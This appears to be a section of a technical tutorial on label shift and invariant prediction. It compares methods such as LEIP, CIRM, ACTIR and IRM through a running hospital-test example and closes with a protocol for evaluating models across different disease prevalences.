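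Zhang and colleagues' method, LEIP, replaces the repeated averaging with a single pass through the uncertain examples. It first counts the predicted labels of the examples on which the classifier is most confident. It then takes the remaining examples in order of decreasing confidence, corrects each prediction using the proportions counted so far, and adds the most probable label to the count. Finally, it corrects the predictions for all the examples using the resulting proportions and counts the labels again.

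LEIP counts labels instead of averaging probabilities, so it only needs the most probable class to be right after each correction. Zhang and colleagues report that it consistently beat expectation-maximization on handwritten digits and small photographs, under several calibrations and sizes of shift. A good classifier is confident and nearly always right on those tasks, as LEIP assumes. On the hospital test, LEIP would estimate a prevalence of either 0% or 31%, depending on how it treats ties at the confidence threshold. Expectation-maximization is the better choice when the classes overlap this much.

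### Without unlabelled data

When a developer has to deliver a model before the new hospital has collected any data, published prevalence figures can be used for P_t(Y), provided they describe the patients who will take the test. Prevalence in the general population is usually lower than in a specialist clinic.

It is safer to calculate the predictions for a range of plausible values:

| Assumed prevalence | Risk after a positive test | Risk after a negative test |
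| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 2.9% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 5.8% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 13.6% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 25% | 1.6% |

If the hospital follows up every patient with a risk above 5%, it should follow up the positives whenever the prevalence exceeds 1.7%, and none of the negatives at any prevalence in this range. The exact prevalence then matters only if it may be below 1.7%.

With many classes, a range of class proportions needs some structure. According to Sun and colleagues, Makino and colleagues raise the training proportions to the power 1 − α and report results for several values of α. At α = 0 the proportions don't change, and at α = 1 all classes are equally common. How to choose α is an open problem, and the method covers only a narrow set of proportions. For example, if the training proportions come from hospital A, where the classes are already equally common, every α gives 50%.

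The third option is to guard against the worst case. Diagnosing every positive patient as sick has an error of up to 30%, depending on the prevalence. Diagnosing only a random five in six of the positives would make the error 25% in both classes, and so 25% at any prevalence. With a graded score, moving the threshold can have the same effect without choosing patients at random. But if the prevalence turns out to be 2%, the error would still be 25%, while diagnosing nobody would be wrong for only 2% of patients.

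One can also train the model to minimize the loss in whichever group has the highest loss. Sun and colleagues compared methods for recognizing blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where the groups were combinations of hair colour and sex. Training this way raised accuracy in the worst group from 80.8% to 87.4% but lowered average accuracy from 95.9% to 94.7%.

### When the features change along with the proportions

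Tachet des Combes and colleagues' generalized label shift assumes only that Φ(X) is stable within each class. Both estimation methods still work under this assumption if we apply them to Φ(X) instead of X, but it is hard to find Φ for a new hospital without labels.

If we knew the new prevalence, we could weight hospital A's patients to match it and look for features with the same overall distribution in both places. Suppose the new hospital uses the portable scanner for half of its sick and half of its healthy patients:

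| Feature | Hospital A | Hospital A weighted to 2% sick | New hospital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive test | 60% | 31.2% | 31.2% |
| Portable scanner | 50% | 21.2% | 50% |

Weighting makes matching keep the test and reject the scanner, instead of the reverse. But the weights depend on the prevalence, which we have to estimate from the features. If we estimate it from the scanner, which hospital A uses for 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy, we get (0.5 − 0.2)/0.6 = 50%. All the weights are then 1, and scanner use matches perfectly. A procedure that alternates between estimating the prevalence and matching the features could settle on either the test or the scanner. Chen and Bühlmann similarly object that methods of this type are not guaranteed to find the stable features.

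*Test-time adaptation* adjusts a trained model with unlabelled data from the place where it will be used, usually to cope with changes in the input. *Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports that such methods often lose much of their accuracy when the class proportions change too. A model's confusions between classes follow similar patterns under different changes to the input, so the paper proposes training a separate component to recognize these patterns and refine the predictions.

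### Conditional invariant residual matching

Labels from a second training hospital can break the deadlock between the test and the scanner, because scanner use within each class differs between hospitals A and B. Chen and Bühlmann's *conditional invariant residual matching* (CIRM) uses this information first:

1. Apply the conditional invariance penalty to the labelled training environments to find a stable score s(X).
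2. Treat the score as a stand-in for the label. From each feature X_j, subtract θ_j·s(X), where θ_j is the covariance of X_j with the label divided by the covariance of s(X) with the label.
3. Fit a linear model on one training environment. Require its coefficients, applied to these residuals, to give the same average there and in the new environment.

For example, two blood markers might each average 1 unit higher in sick patients than in healthy ones. The first behaves the same way in every hospital, but each hospital's machine adds its own offset to the second. Prevalence is 48 percentage points lower in the new hospital than in hospital A, so the average of the first marker is 0.48 lower. If the new machine reads 0.3 higher than A's, the average of the second marker is only 0.18 lower. Subtracting the first marker from the second removes the effect of prevalence and leaves the 0.3 difference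 between the machines, so step 3 drops the second marker.

If the new machine had the same offset as A's, the residual would not change and CIRM would keep the second marker. The conditional invariance penalty alone would discard it, because the offset differs between A and B. CIRM can therefore use more features, but it needs unlabelled data from the new hospital.

Chen and Bühlmann's guarantee covers linear regression with shifts in the averages. If the label's average moves by Δ, matching the overall feature averages adds Δ² to the squared error. CIRM adds Δ²/(1 + k)², where k measures how informative the usable features are about the label. At k = 4, CIRM still adds Δ²/25.

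In simulations with 20 features and 14 training environments, CIRM beat ordinary training on the pooled data in about 95% of runs. Without any stable features, it did so in only 64 of 100 runs. The count was also 64 when the features included causes of the label, but it rose to 96 when Chen and Bühlmann specified which features were causes and removed their influence before matching.

### Adapting to combinations of label and shortcut

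The choice of scanner, which we have so far tried to discard, contains information about a patient. The only problem is that it indicates different things at different hospitals. Sun and colleagues argue that a model should learn what the scanner indicates locally and use that information. They compare shortcuts like this one to disease prevalence, which also varies from place to place and which no doctor would ignore.

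At hospital D from the previous section, half the patients are sick and the scanner habits are the reverse of A's. A model that learned A's habits is wrong for 53% of D's patients, and the test alone is wrong for 20%. Someone who knew D's habits would diagnose disease only when the test was positive and the scan was done on the fixed machine, and would be wrong for 17%.

We can learn those habits without labels. In hospital D, 42% of the patients with a portable scan test positive, compared with 78% of the others. The usual formula gives a prevalence of (0.42 − 0.3)/0.6 = 20% in the first group and (0.78 − 0.3)/0.6 = 80% in the second. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood, Singh and colleagues) likewise uses stable predictions to exploit unstable features where the model will be used.

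Sun and colleagues' method, *test-time label-shift adaptation*, treats each combination of label y and shortcut z as a class of its own. It assumes that P(X|Y,Z) is stable while the proportions P(Y,Z) may change in any way:

1. Train a classifier to predict the combination (y, z), with an offset for how common each combination is, so that the classifier does not simply learn the training association.
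2. Convert its output back to the training proportions and calibrate it.
3. Estimate the new proportions of all combinations by expectation-maximization on unlabelled data. If there are many combinations, a prior that adds a few imaginary examples to each keeps the estimates steady.
4. Correct the probabilities and add them up over z, which gives the probability of each label.

The tests used coloured digits and chest X-rays. In the X-rays, the label was fluid around the lungs and the shortcut was the patient's sex. Label and shortcut were strongly associated in the training data, and 21 test sets ranged from that association to its reverse. Models trained in the ordinary way did steadily worse as the association weakened and then reversed. Models that ignored the shortcut performed about equally well on all the test sets. The adapted model matched them where label and shortcut were unrelated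 and did better where the two were associated in either direction, even with batches of only 64 unlabelled images.

The results on four standard benchmarks were less consistent. Adaptation raised average accuracy from 93.2% with ordinary training to 95.2% on photographs of birds, where unusual backgrounds were more common in the test data. It lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 85.0% on online comments, where the most common combination became even more common, which favoured a model that had specialized in it. The other two benchmarks shifted little, and adaptation made little difference.

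Raising average accuracy can lower accuracy for small groups. The best rule in hospital D never diagnoses disease in a patient with a portable scan, so it misses every sick patient in that group, who make up a fifth of all sick patients. The test alone would miss one in ten of the sick patients with portable scans. In a similar case from Sun and colleagues' supplement, adaptation lowered accuracy on the celebrity photographs from 84.7% to 51.3% for one combination of hair colour and sex. A hospital that cares about each group separately should prefer the model that ignores the shortcut, or set a separate threshold for each group. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that some uses of attributes such as sex are forbidden regardless of their effect on accuracy.

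The method also needs the shortcut's value in the training data. When about 94% of these values were missing and a model filled them in, accuracy in the worst group stayed about the same on the bird photographs but fell from 79% to 67% on the online comments. The method cannot handle a shortcut that nobody has recorded.

### Partial invariance

Goddard and Xiang's method, from November 2026, also adapts to the new environment, but it is meant for problems with both causes and effects. In these problems, the risk of disease given its causes may change, as in an outbreak. Neither IRM nor class-conditional matching suits this case.

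Goddard and Xiang split the probability of the label into two parts:

P_e(Y=y | X_S=x) = ρ_y(x, ψᵉ(x))

X_S is a chosen set of features. The function ρ_y is the same in every environment, so we can estimate it from labelled training data. The function ψᵉ changes between environments, but we can estimate it from unlabelled data in the new environment because it does not involve the label.

In their toy example, the label has two values, a cause X₁, and an effect X₂ whose average is g_y(X₁) for label y. This average depends on the label and the cause in the same way everywhere. In the new environment, the average of X₂ among cases with X₁ = x is a mixture of g₁(x) and g₂(x), and solving for the mixing share gives

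P_t(Y=1|x) = (E_t[X₂|x] − g₂(x)) / (g₁(x) − g₂(x))

Here ψ is E_t[X₂|x], which needs no labels, and the rest of the formula is ρ. It is the confusion-matrix calculation from the start of this section, done separately for each value of the cause.

Suppose X₁ is the chemical exposure, X₂ is the test, and 54% of exposed patients and 33% of unexposed patients in a new hospital test positive. The formula gives risks of (0.54 − 0.3)/0.6 = 40% and (0.33 − 0.3)/0.6 = 5%. In the training hospitals, 55% of exposed patients were sick, so the method has detected a change in the effect of exposure. It would work equally well if an unrecorded cause had produced the change.

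The published classifier predicts from X_S alone, so it gives every exposed patient a risk of 40% regardless of their test result. Since the test is equally accurate in exposed and unexposed patients, we can use Bayes' rule to update this risk with the test result. The risk becomes 67% after a positive test and 9% after a negative one.

The idea began with continuous labels. *Learning Invariant Representations under General Interventions on the Response* (Du and Xiang, 2022) considers a label Y = a·X₁ + X₂ + noise, where a differs between environments, and an effect of the label, X₃ = Y + X₁ + noise. The best prediction of Y changes with a, but it always equals ½E[X₃ | X₁, X₂] − X₁ + ½X₃. The expectation can be estimated by regressing X₃ on X₁ and X₂, which needs no labels, so the prediction can be adjusted to the value of a in a new environment.

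When the suitable features are unknown, Goddard and Xiang's algorithm tries the possible choices of X_S and of the stable effects. It penalizes choices whose effects behave differently across the training environments and favors those with a low estimated error in the new environment. The number of choices grows exponentially with the number of features, so larger problems need a partial search. With L classes, the method needs L − 1 stable effects unless one assumes a particular form for P(Y|X_S).

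In simulations with two classes and one stable effect, accuracy averaged about 95%, compared with about 45% for an ordinary neural network. The simulation made the causes work very differently in training and testing, so any fixed model was likely to fail. A second experiment used sensor readings and other measurements from a laboratory light tunnel to infer which of three brightness levels a green lamp had. The environments differed in the lamp's range of brightness. The neural-network version was more accurate than every competing method whichever environment was used for testing, while ordinary models averaged at most about 50%.

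None of those competing methods used the unlabelled test data. The experiments show that adapting helps, but not that this method is better than expectation-maximization, which would have been a natural comparison in the light tunnel. Goddard and Xiang also assume that the stable effects are exactly stable and leave approximate stability to future work. Small violations can cause large errors when the disease is rare. If the new hospital's false alarm rate were 33% instead of 30%, the estimated risk for unexposed patients would rise from 5% to almost 10%.

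## Test the model under several class proportions

Most tests of IRM keep the class proportions constant. Such a test can show whether a model relies on a shortcut, but not whether its probabilities are right where the disease is rarer or more common.

### Constant proportions in theory and benchmarks

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, state the assumption openly. In their model the label is positive with the same probability η in every environment. A stable feature z then has mean μ in the positive class and −μ in the negative class, with variance σ² in both, so that

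log-odds of a positive label given z = (2μ/σ²) · z + log [η/(1 − η)]

Since η never changes, one classifier on z is optimal in every environment. If η differed between environments, as prevalence does between hospitals A and B, the last term would differ too and z would violate IRM's constraint. For linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that IRM finds exactly the stable features if there are more training environments than shortcut dimensions, and otherwise relies on shortcuts. The guarantee of finding the stable features requires a constant η, but IRM relies on shortcuts when there are too few environments even if η is constant.

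The coloured digits have the same limitation, and researchers still use them in this form. Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, argue that larger differences between training environments help a model learn stable features. In their digit experiment, they compared two pairs of training environments. The colour disagrees with the label in 10% and 50% of images in one pair, and in 10% and 20% in the other. Their theory measures shift by the KL divergence between joint distributions, which a difference in class proportions would also increase. But the digit experiment varies only the colour, so it provides no evidence that differences in class proportions help.

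### Nine text experiments with balanced classes

Grunenwald and colleagues ran the most systematic recent test of IRM on text, published in November 2026. They used 100,000 book reviews (helpful or not), 127,600 news articles (four topics) and 87,533 film plots (thriller or romance). A pretrained language model, DistilBERT, turned each text into a list of numbers, and only a linear classifier on top of it was trained, once with ERM and once with IRMv1. They created shortcuts in three ways:

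- **Label-generated:** They inserted a neutral word, such as "moon" or "sun", before common words like "the" and "of". It matched the label in 70% of texts in one training environment and 90% in the other, and in none of the test texts. They also flipped 20% of the training labels to make the real content less reliable.
- **Confounding:** A hidden variable influenced the label, and a noisy copy of it determined the inserted word. The copy was wrong 1% of the time in one training environment, 10% in the other, and always in the test.
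- **Selection:** They inserted nothing, but chose texts so that an existing feature went with the label. For film plots this was length, with mostly long romances and short thrillers in training and only the opposite in the test.

The table gives test accuracy with the shortcut reversed, for ordinary training and then IRM.

| Shortcut | Book reviews | News articles | Film plots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
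| Label-generated | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Confounding | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRM was ahead in all nine cases, but it was behind in all nine on new data that resembled the training data, by 2.2 to 11.7 points, because the shortcuts still helped there.

The search for the penalty weight gave less uniform results. It covered four levels of label noise and averaged over different shortcut strengths. At the chosen weight, ordinary training was more accurate than IRM in all 12 combinations of data set and noise level with a confounder, even though the paper describes IRM as consistently better. The gains under confounding therefore seem to depend on the exact settings. The search also compared weights by their accuracy on data with the shortcut reversed, which a developer preparing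 a model for an unknown hospital would not have.

All nine experiments had balanced classes in both training and testing. Grunenwald and colleagues therefore present the results on film plots, their anticausal task, as evidence that IRM can work when class prevalence is stable, not that it is robust to arbitrary shifts in anticausal text problems. They also list the artificial shortcuts and the frozen language model as limitations.

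Another experiment used a naturally occurring shortcut, gender, in the task of telling two professions apart from short biographies. The person's gender matched the profession's usual gender in 99% of examples in one training environment, 80% in the other, and none in the test set. Averaged over ten pairs of professions, accuracy rose from 43% with ordinary training to 79% with IRM. The classes were balanced here too.

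### An average that conceals two opposite errors

Accuracy over all classes can hide a shortcut even in a balanced test. Grunenwald and colleagues inserted actors' names into film reviews and trained a model to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Morgan Freeman's name usually appeared in positive reviews and Adam Sandler's in negative ones. They then measured how much lower accuracy was when they inserted the misleading name than when they inserted no name.

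With ordinary training, the fall in accuracy averaged 18.6 points over the two classes. With IRM at a penalty weight of 100, accuracy fell by 14.8 points on negative reviews but rose by 5.1 on positive ones, so the average fall was only 4.9 even though the model still depended on the names. It had started using Adam Sandler's name as weak evidence of a good review.

The average also depends on the class proportions. If 80% of the reviews were negative, the same model would lose 0.8 × 14.8 − 0.2 × 5.1 = 10.8 points. If 20% were negative, it would gain 1.1 points. The figures for each class would be the same in both cases.

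### ACTIR and its two parts

An earlier method for anticausal problems allows a rough comparison between balanced and unbalanced data. Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, split the predicted log-odds into a stable part and an adaptable part:

fᵉ(X) = g(X) + Mᵉ · h(X)

The functions g and h are the same in every environment, and only the multiplier Mᵉ changes. In a new environment, one can use g alone or estimate Mᵉ from a few labelled examples. This method is called ACTIR.

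In the hospital example, g would be the log likelihood ratio of the test, and h would be +1 for a portable scan and −1 for any other scan. At hospital A, where portable scans are four times as common among the sick as among the healthy, M should be ln 4 = 1.39. It should be 0 at hospital C, where the scanner is uninformative, and −1.39 at hospital D, where A's pattern is reversed. A difference in prevalence would require another constant, which the adaptable part can supply only if h includes one.

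To separate the two parts without knowing the shortcut, ACTIR uses a consequence of the causal structure. If the label causes the stable features, and the shortcut neither affects them nor depends on them within a class, then g(X) and h(X) are independent given the label. The test and the scanner meet this condition. Independence is hard to measure, so the training penalty uses a weaker requirement:

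average of g(X) · (h(X) − average of h in the same class) = 0

This quantity is the covariance of g and h within each class, averaged over the classes. A positive covariance among the sick can therefore cancel a negative one among the healthy, depending on the class proportions. Jiang and Veitch acknowledge that even full independence is only a necessary condition, so a pair of functions can satisfy it without separating stable features from shortcuts.

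ACTIR worked when the classes were balanced and the data fit its assumptions. On the coloured digits, test accuracy was 28% for ordinary training, 60% for IRM and 70% for ACTIR's stable part. Using ten labelled test examples raised ACTIR's accuracy to 85%. When a cause of the label also influenced the shortcut, which breaks the independence condition, accuracy was 44% for ACTIR and 70% for IRM.

### PACS and VLCS

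Jiang and Veitch also tested ACTIR on two image datasets. PACS has seven classes, such as dogs and guitars, in four styles. They resampled it so that every style had the same balanced class proportions. VLCS has five classes of photographs from four sources, and they kept its unequal class proportions. In each row, the model trained on the other three environments of that dataset.

| Test environment | Ordinary training | IRM | ACTIR, stable part |
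| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PACS: art | 79.3% | 78.7% | 82.6% |
| PACS: cartoon | 74.3% | 75.4% | 76.6% |
| PACS: photo | 93.0% | 93.3% | 94.2% |
| PACS: sketch | 65.4% | 65.6% | 62.1% |
| VLCS: Caltech | 95.3% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| VLCS: LabelMe | 64.6% | 64.7% | 64.3% |
| VLCS: SUN | 69.9% | 69.6% | 72.3% |
| VLCS: VOC | 72.7% | 72.9% | 74.1% |

On VLCS, ACTIR's differences from ordinary training are small and mixed, ranging from −0.2 to +2.4 points. The unequal classes are not an obvious cause, because the average difference is +0.9 points both on VLCS and on the balanced collection, where the results vary more. IRM barely differs from ordinary training on either collection.

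The comparison shows that unequal proportions of the kind found in VLCS did not make ACTIR collapse. It can't show how much they hurt its performance, because the two collections also differ in their pictures, classes and shortcuts. Measuring that would require training on VLCS twice, once as it is and once resampled, and using the same test images both times. The table also gives only accuracy, which may hardly change when the probabilities are wrong.

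Differences in tuning can be larger than any of these gains. On tissue images from several hospitals, ACTIR scored 78% and ordinary training 71%, but Eastwood and colleagues later found that all methods performed similarly on the same data when properly tuned. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports significant gains over ordinary training only when the artificial shortcut was extreme and was reversed in the test data.

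### A test protocol

The following procedure tests separately for wrong class proportions and for shortcuts. It needs labelled patients from a hospital whose data were not used for training or tuning.

1. Save the model's score for every patient, along with the diagnosis and any recorded shortcut, such as the scanner.
2. Draw test sets with 5%, 20%, 50% and 80% sick patients. Choose at random within each class, so that only the proportions change. Repeat the draws many times.
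3. Apply the correction for class proportions exactly as the new hospital would. If the hospital would have to estimate its prevalence from unlabelled data, estimate it from the test set in the same way.
4. Report recall for each class (the share of the sick and of the healthy that the model classifies correctly), log loss and calibration, as well as accuracy.
5. Repeat all this with different scanner habits. For example, choose patients so that 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy have portable scans, then half of each group, then 20% and 80%.

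With 100 sick and 900 healthy patients, a test set that is 80% sick can include all 100 sick patients but only 25 healthy ones, unless patients appear more than once. If recall on healthy patients is 70%, its standard error in a single draw is 9 points. Repeated draws can use all 900 healthy patients, but recall on sick patients is still estimated from only 100 people.

Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, show why it also helps to test many different proportions. They resampled saved predictions on five text data sets to compare a commercial model, Jev, with a classifier trained for each task. Across 50 sets of class proportions, Jev's calibration error grew significantly more than the classifier's on one data set, by 1.7 points. Across 2,000 sets, the difference was at most one point on every data set.

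Resampling one hospital's patients by class keeps P(X|Y) fixed. It therefore tests the probabilities and the correction, but not whether the disease looks the same elsewhere. Testing that requires data from patients at other hospitals.

### Results to expect

Consider three models at a hospital where the medical test works as usual:

- The *correct* model uses the test result and the right prevalence for each test set.
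- The *miscalibrated* model always gives the probabilities for hospital A, 75% after a positive result and 12.5% after a negative one.
- The *shortcut* model uses the right prevalence too, but combines the test with the scanner habits of hospital A.

For the yes-or-no diagnosis, each model diagnoses disease when its likelihood ratio is above 1, at every prevalence. The first two models therefore diagnose disease whenever the test is positive, and the shortcut model does so only when there is both a positive test and a portable scan.

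| Model | Recall, sick | Recall, healthy | Accuracy at 5% sick | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 90% | 70% | 71% | 74% | 80% | 86% |
| Miscalibrated | 90% | 70% | 71% | 74% | 80% | 86% |
| Shortcut, scanner habits as in A | 72% | 94% | 93% | 90% | 83% | 76% |
| Shortcut, habits reversed | 18% | 76% | 73% | 64% | 47% | 30% |

Accuracy does not reliably distinguish the first two models. When 5% of people are sick and the scanner habits are reversed, the shortcut model even has higher accuracy than the correct one, although the shortcut model misses 82% of the sick people. Recall for each class shows this failure.

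The next table gives the log loss, with the average predicted risk in brackets. The average should equal the prevalence.

| Model | 5% sick | 20% sick | 50% sick | 80% sick |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 0.16 (5%) | 0.37 (20%) | 0.49 (50%) | 0.36 (80%) |
| Miscalibrated | 0.51 (33%) | 0.50 (39%) | 0.49 (50%) | 0.48 (61%) |
| Shortcut, scanner habits as in A | 0.13 (5%) | 0.28 (20%) | 0.36 (50%) | 0.27 (80%) |
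| Shortcut, habits reversed | 0.28 (11%) | 0.70 (26%) | 0.91 (47%) | 0.65 (73%) |

In the balanced test set, the miscalibrated model is identical to the correct one. When 5% of patients are sick, its log loss is three times the correct model's. It also does worse than predicting a 5% risk for everyone, which has a loss of 0.20. A baseline like this should be reported with every log loss, because even a perfect model's loss depends on the prevalence. Judged by its loss alone, the miscalibrated model seems to perform almost equally well at every prevalence.

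A model can be poorly calibrated even when its average predicted risk is nearly right. With reversed habits and balanced classes, the shortcut model's average prediction is 47%, close to the true 50%. But it predicts a 92% risk for patients with a positive test and a portable scan, and only 43% of them are sick. A better check is to group patients by predicted risk and compare each group's average prediction with the share who are sick.

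The shortcut model has lower log loss than the correct one at every prevalence as long as the scanner habits match hospital A's, so changing the prevalence alone would never reveal the shortcut. Likewise, reversing the shortcut in a balanced test would never reveal the miscalibrated model. If both change at once, as in Wang and Veitch's two-bit experiment, a drop in accuracy does not show which change caused it.

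If the data don't record the shortcut, one can sometimes add it to the input, as with the actors' names. Testing several strengths of the association between the shortcut and the label is better than testing a single reversal. Eastwood and colleagues, for example, tested their models on digits with a range of associations between colour and label.

### Thresholds and summary scores

Hospitals often set the threshold on the corrected probability instead of the likelihood ratio. Recall then changes with the prevalence even for a correct model. When 5% of patients are sick, a positive test means a risk of only 14%, so the correct model with a threshold of 50% diagnoses nobody. Its accuracy is 95%, but its recall for the sick is zero. If missing a sick patient is worse than a false alarm, the threshold should be lower, and the evaluation should weight each error by the harm it does.

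Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested these choices on 30 medical image tasks. They measured each model on a balanced test set and then on sets where the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration got worse as the proportions moved away from balance. Weighting the calibration data by the new proportions and adding a constant for each class fixed this, but dividing the scores by a single number did not. Thresholds tuned on the balanced set did not work well on the unbalanced sets. Without recalibration, accuracy differed from its value on the balanced set by up to 18 points.

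They recommend the *expected cost*, which multiplies each class's error rate by the cost of that error and by the class's prevalence where the model will be used, then adds the results. Once the costs are set, it needs only the recall figures and an estimate of the new prevalence. If 5% of patients are sick and missing one costs ten times as much as a false alarm, diagnosing every patient with a positive result has an expected cost of 0.05 × 0.1 × 10 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.335 per patient. Diagnosing nobody has an expected cost of 0.5, even though it is 95% accurate.

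A threshold can also create a false difference between methods. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (2026) describes a new method that seemed to improve the F1 score by 0.089 on diabetes data. The F1 score combines recall for the sick with the share of diagnoses that are right. The positive class was more common in the test population, and the gain came from using a threshold of 0.5 for every model. It vanished once the baseline's threshold was chosen on the training population. The area under the ROC curve had correctly shown no improvement, because it measures only how well a model ranks the sick above the healthy. For the same reason, it can't detect a wrong intercept, so it does not replace log loss.

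### Choosing the settings

The penalty weight and other settings should be chosen using a validation hospital that is separate from the training and test hospitals and has a different prevalence from the training data. If the prevalence were the same, a mistake in the correction for class proportions would have no effect and would go unnoticed.

Each candidate should get its correction before the comparison. Otherwise a model can score best just because its built-in prevalence matches the validation hospital's. For example, IRMv1 with a very large penalty weight gives probabilities that are right only at a prevalence of 41%. It would look perfectly calibrated in a validation hospital with that prevalence but be badly wrong at 5%. For a model like this, whose built-in prevalence is unknown, one can refit the intercept on half of the validation patients and calculate the log loss on the other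 half.

If the prevalence at the place of use is unknown, a model can be chosen by its average performance over plausible values. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) builds this uncertainty into the evaluation, along with the relative severity of the two kinds of error. A clinic that expects 2% to 10% of its patients to be sick should not choose its model on a balanced test set, which gives the error rate on healthy patients too little weight.
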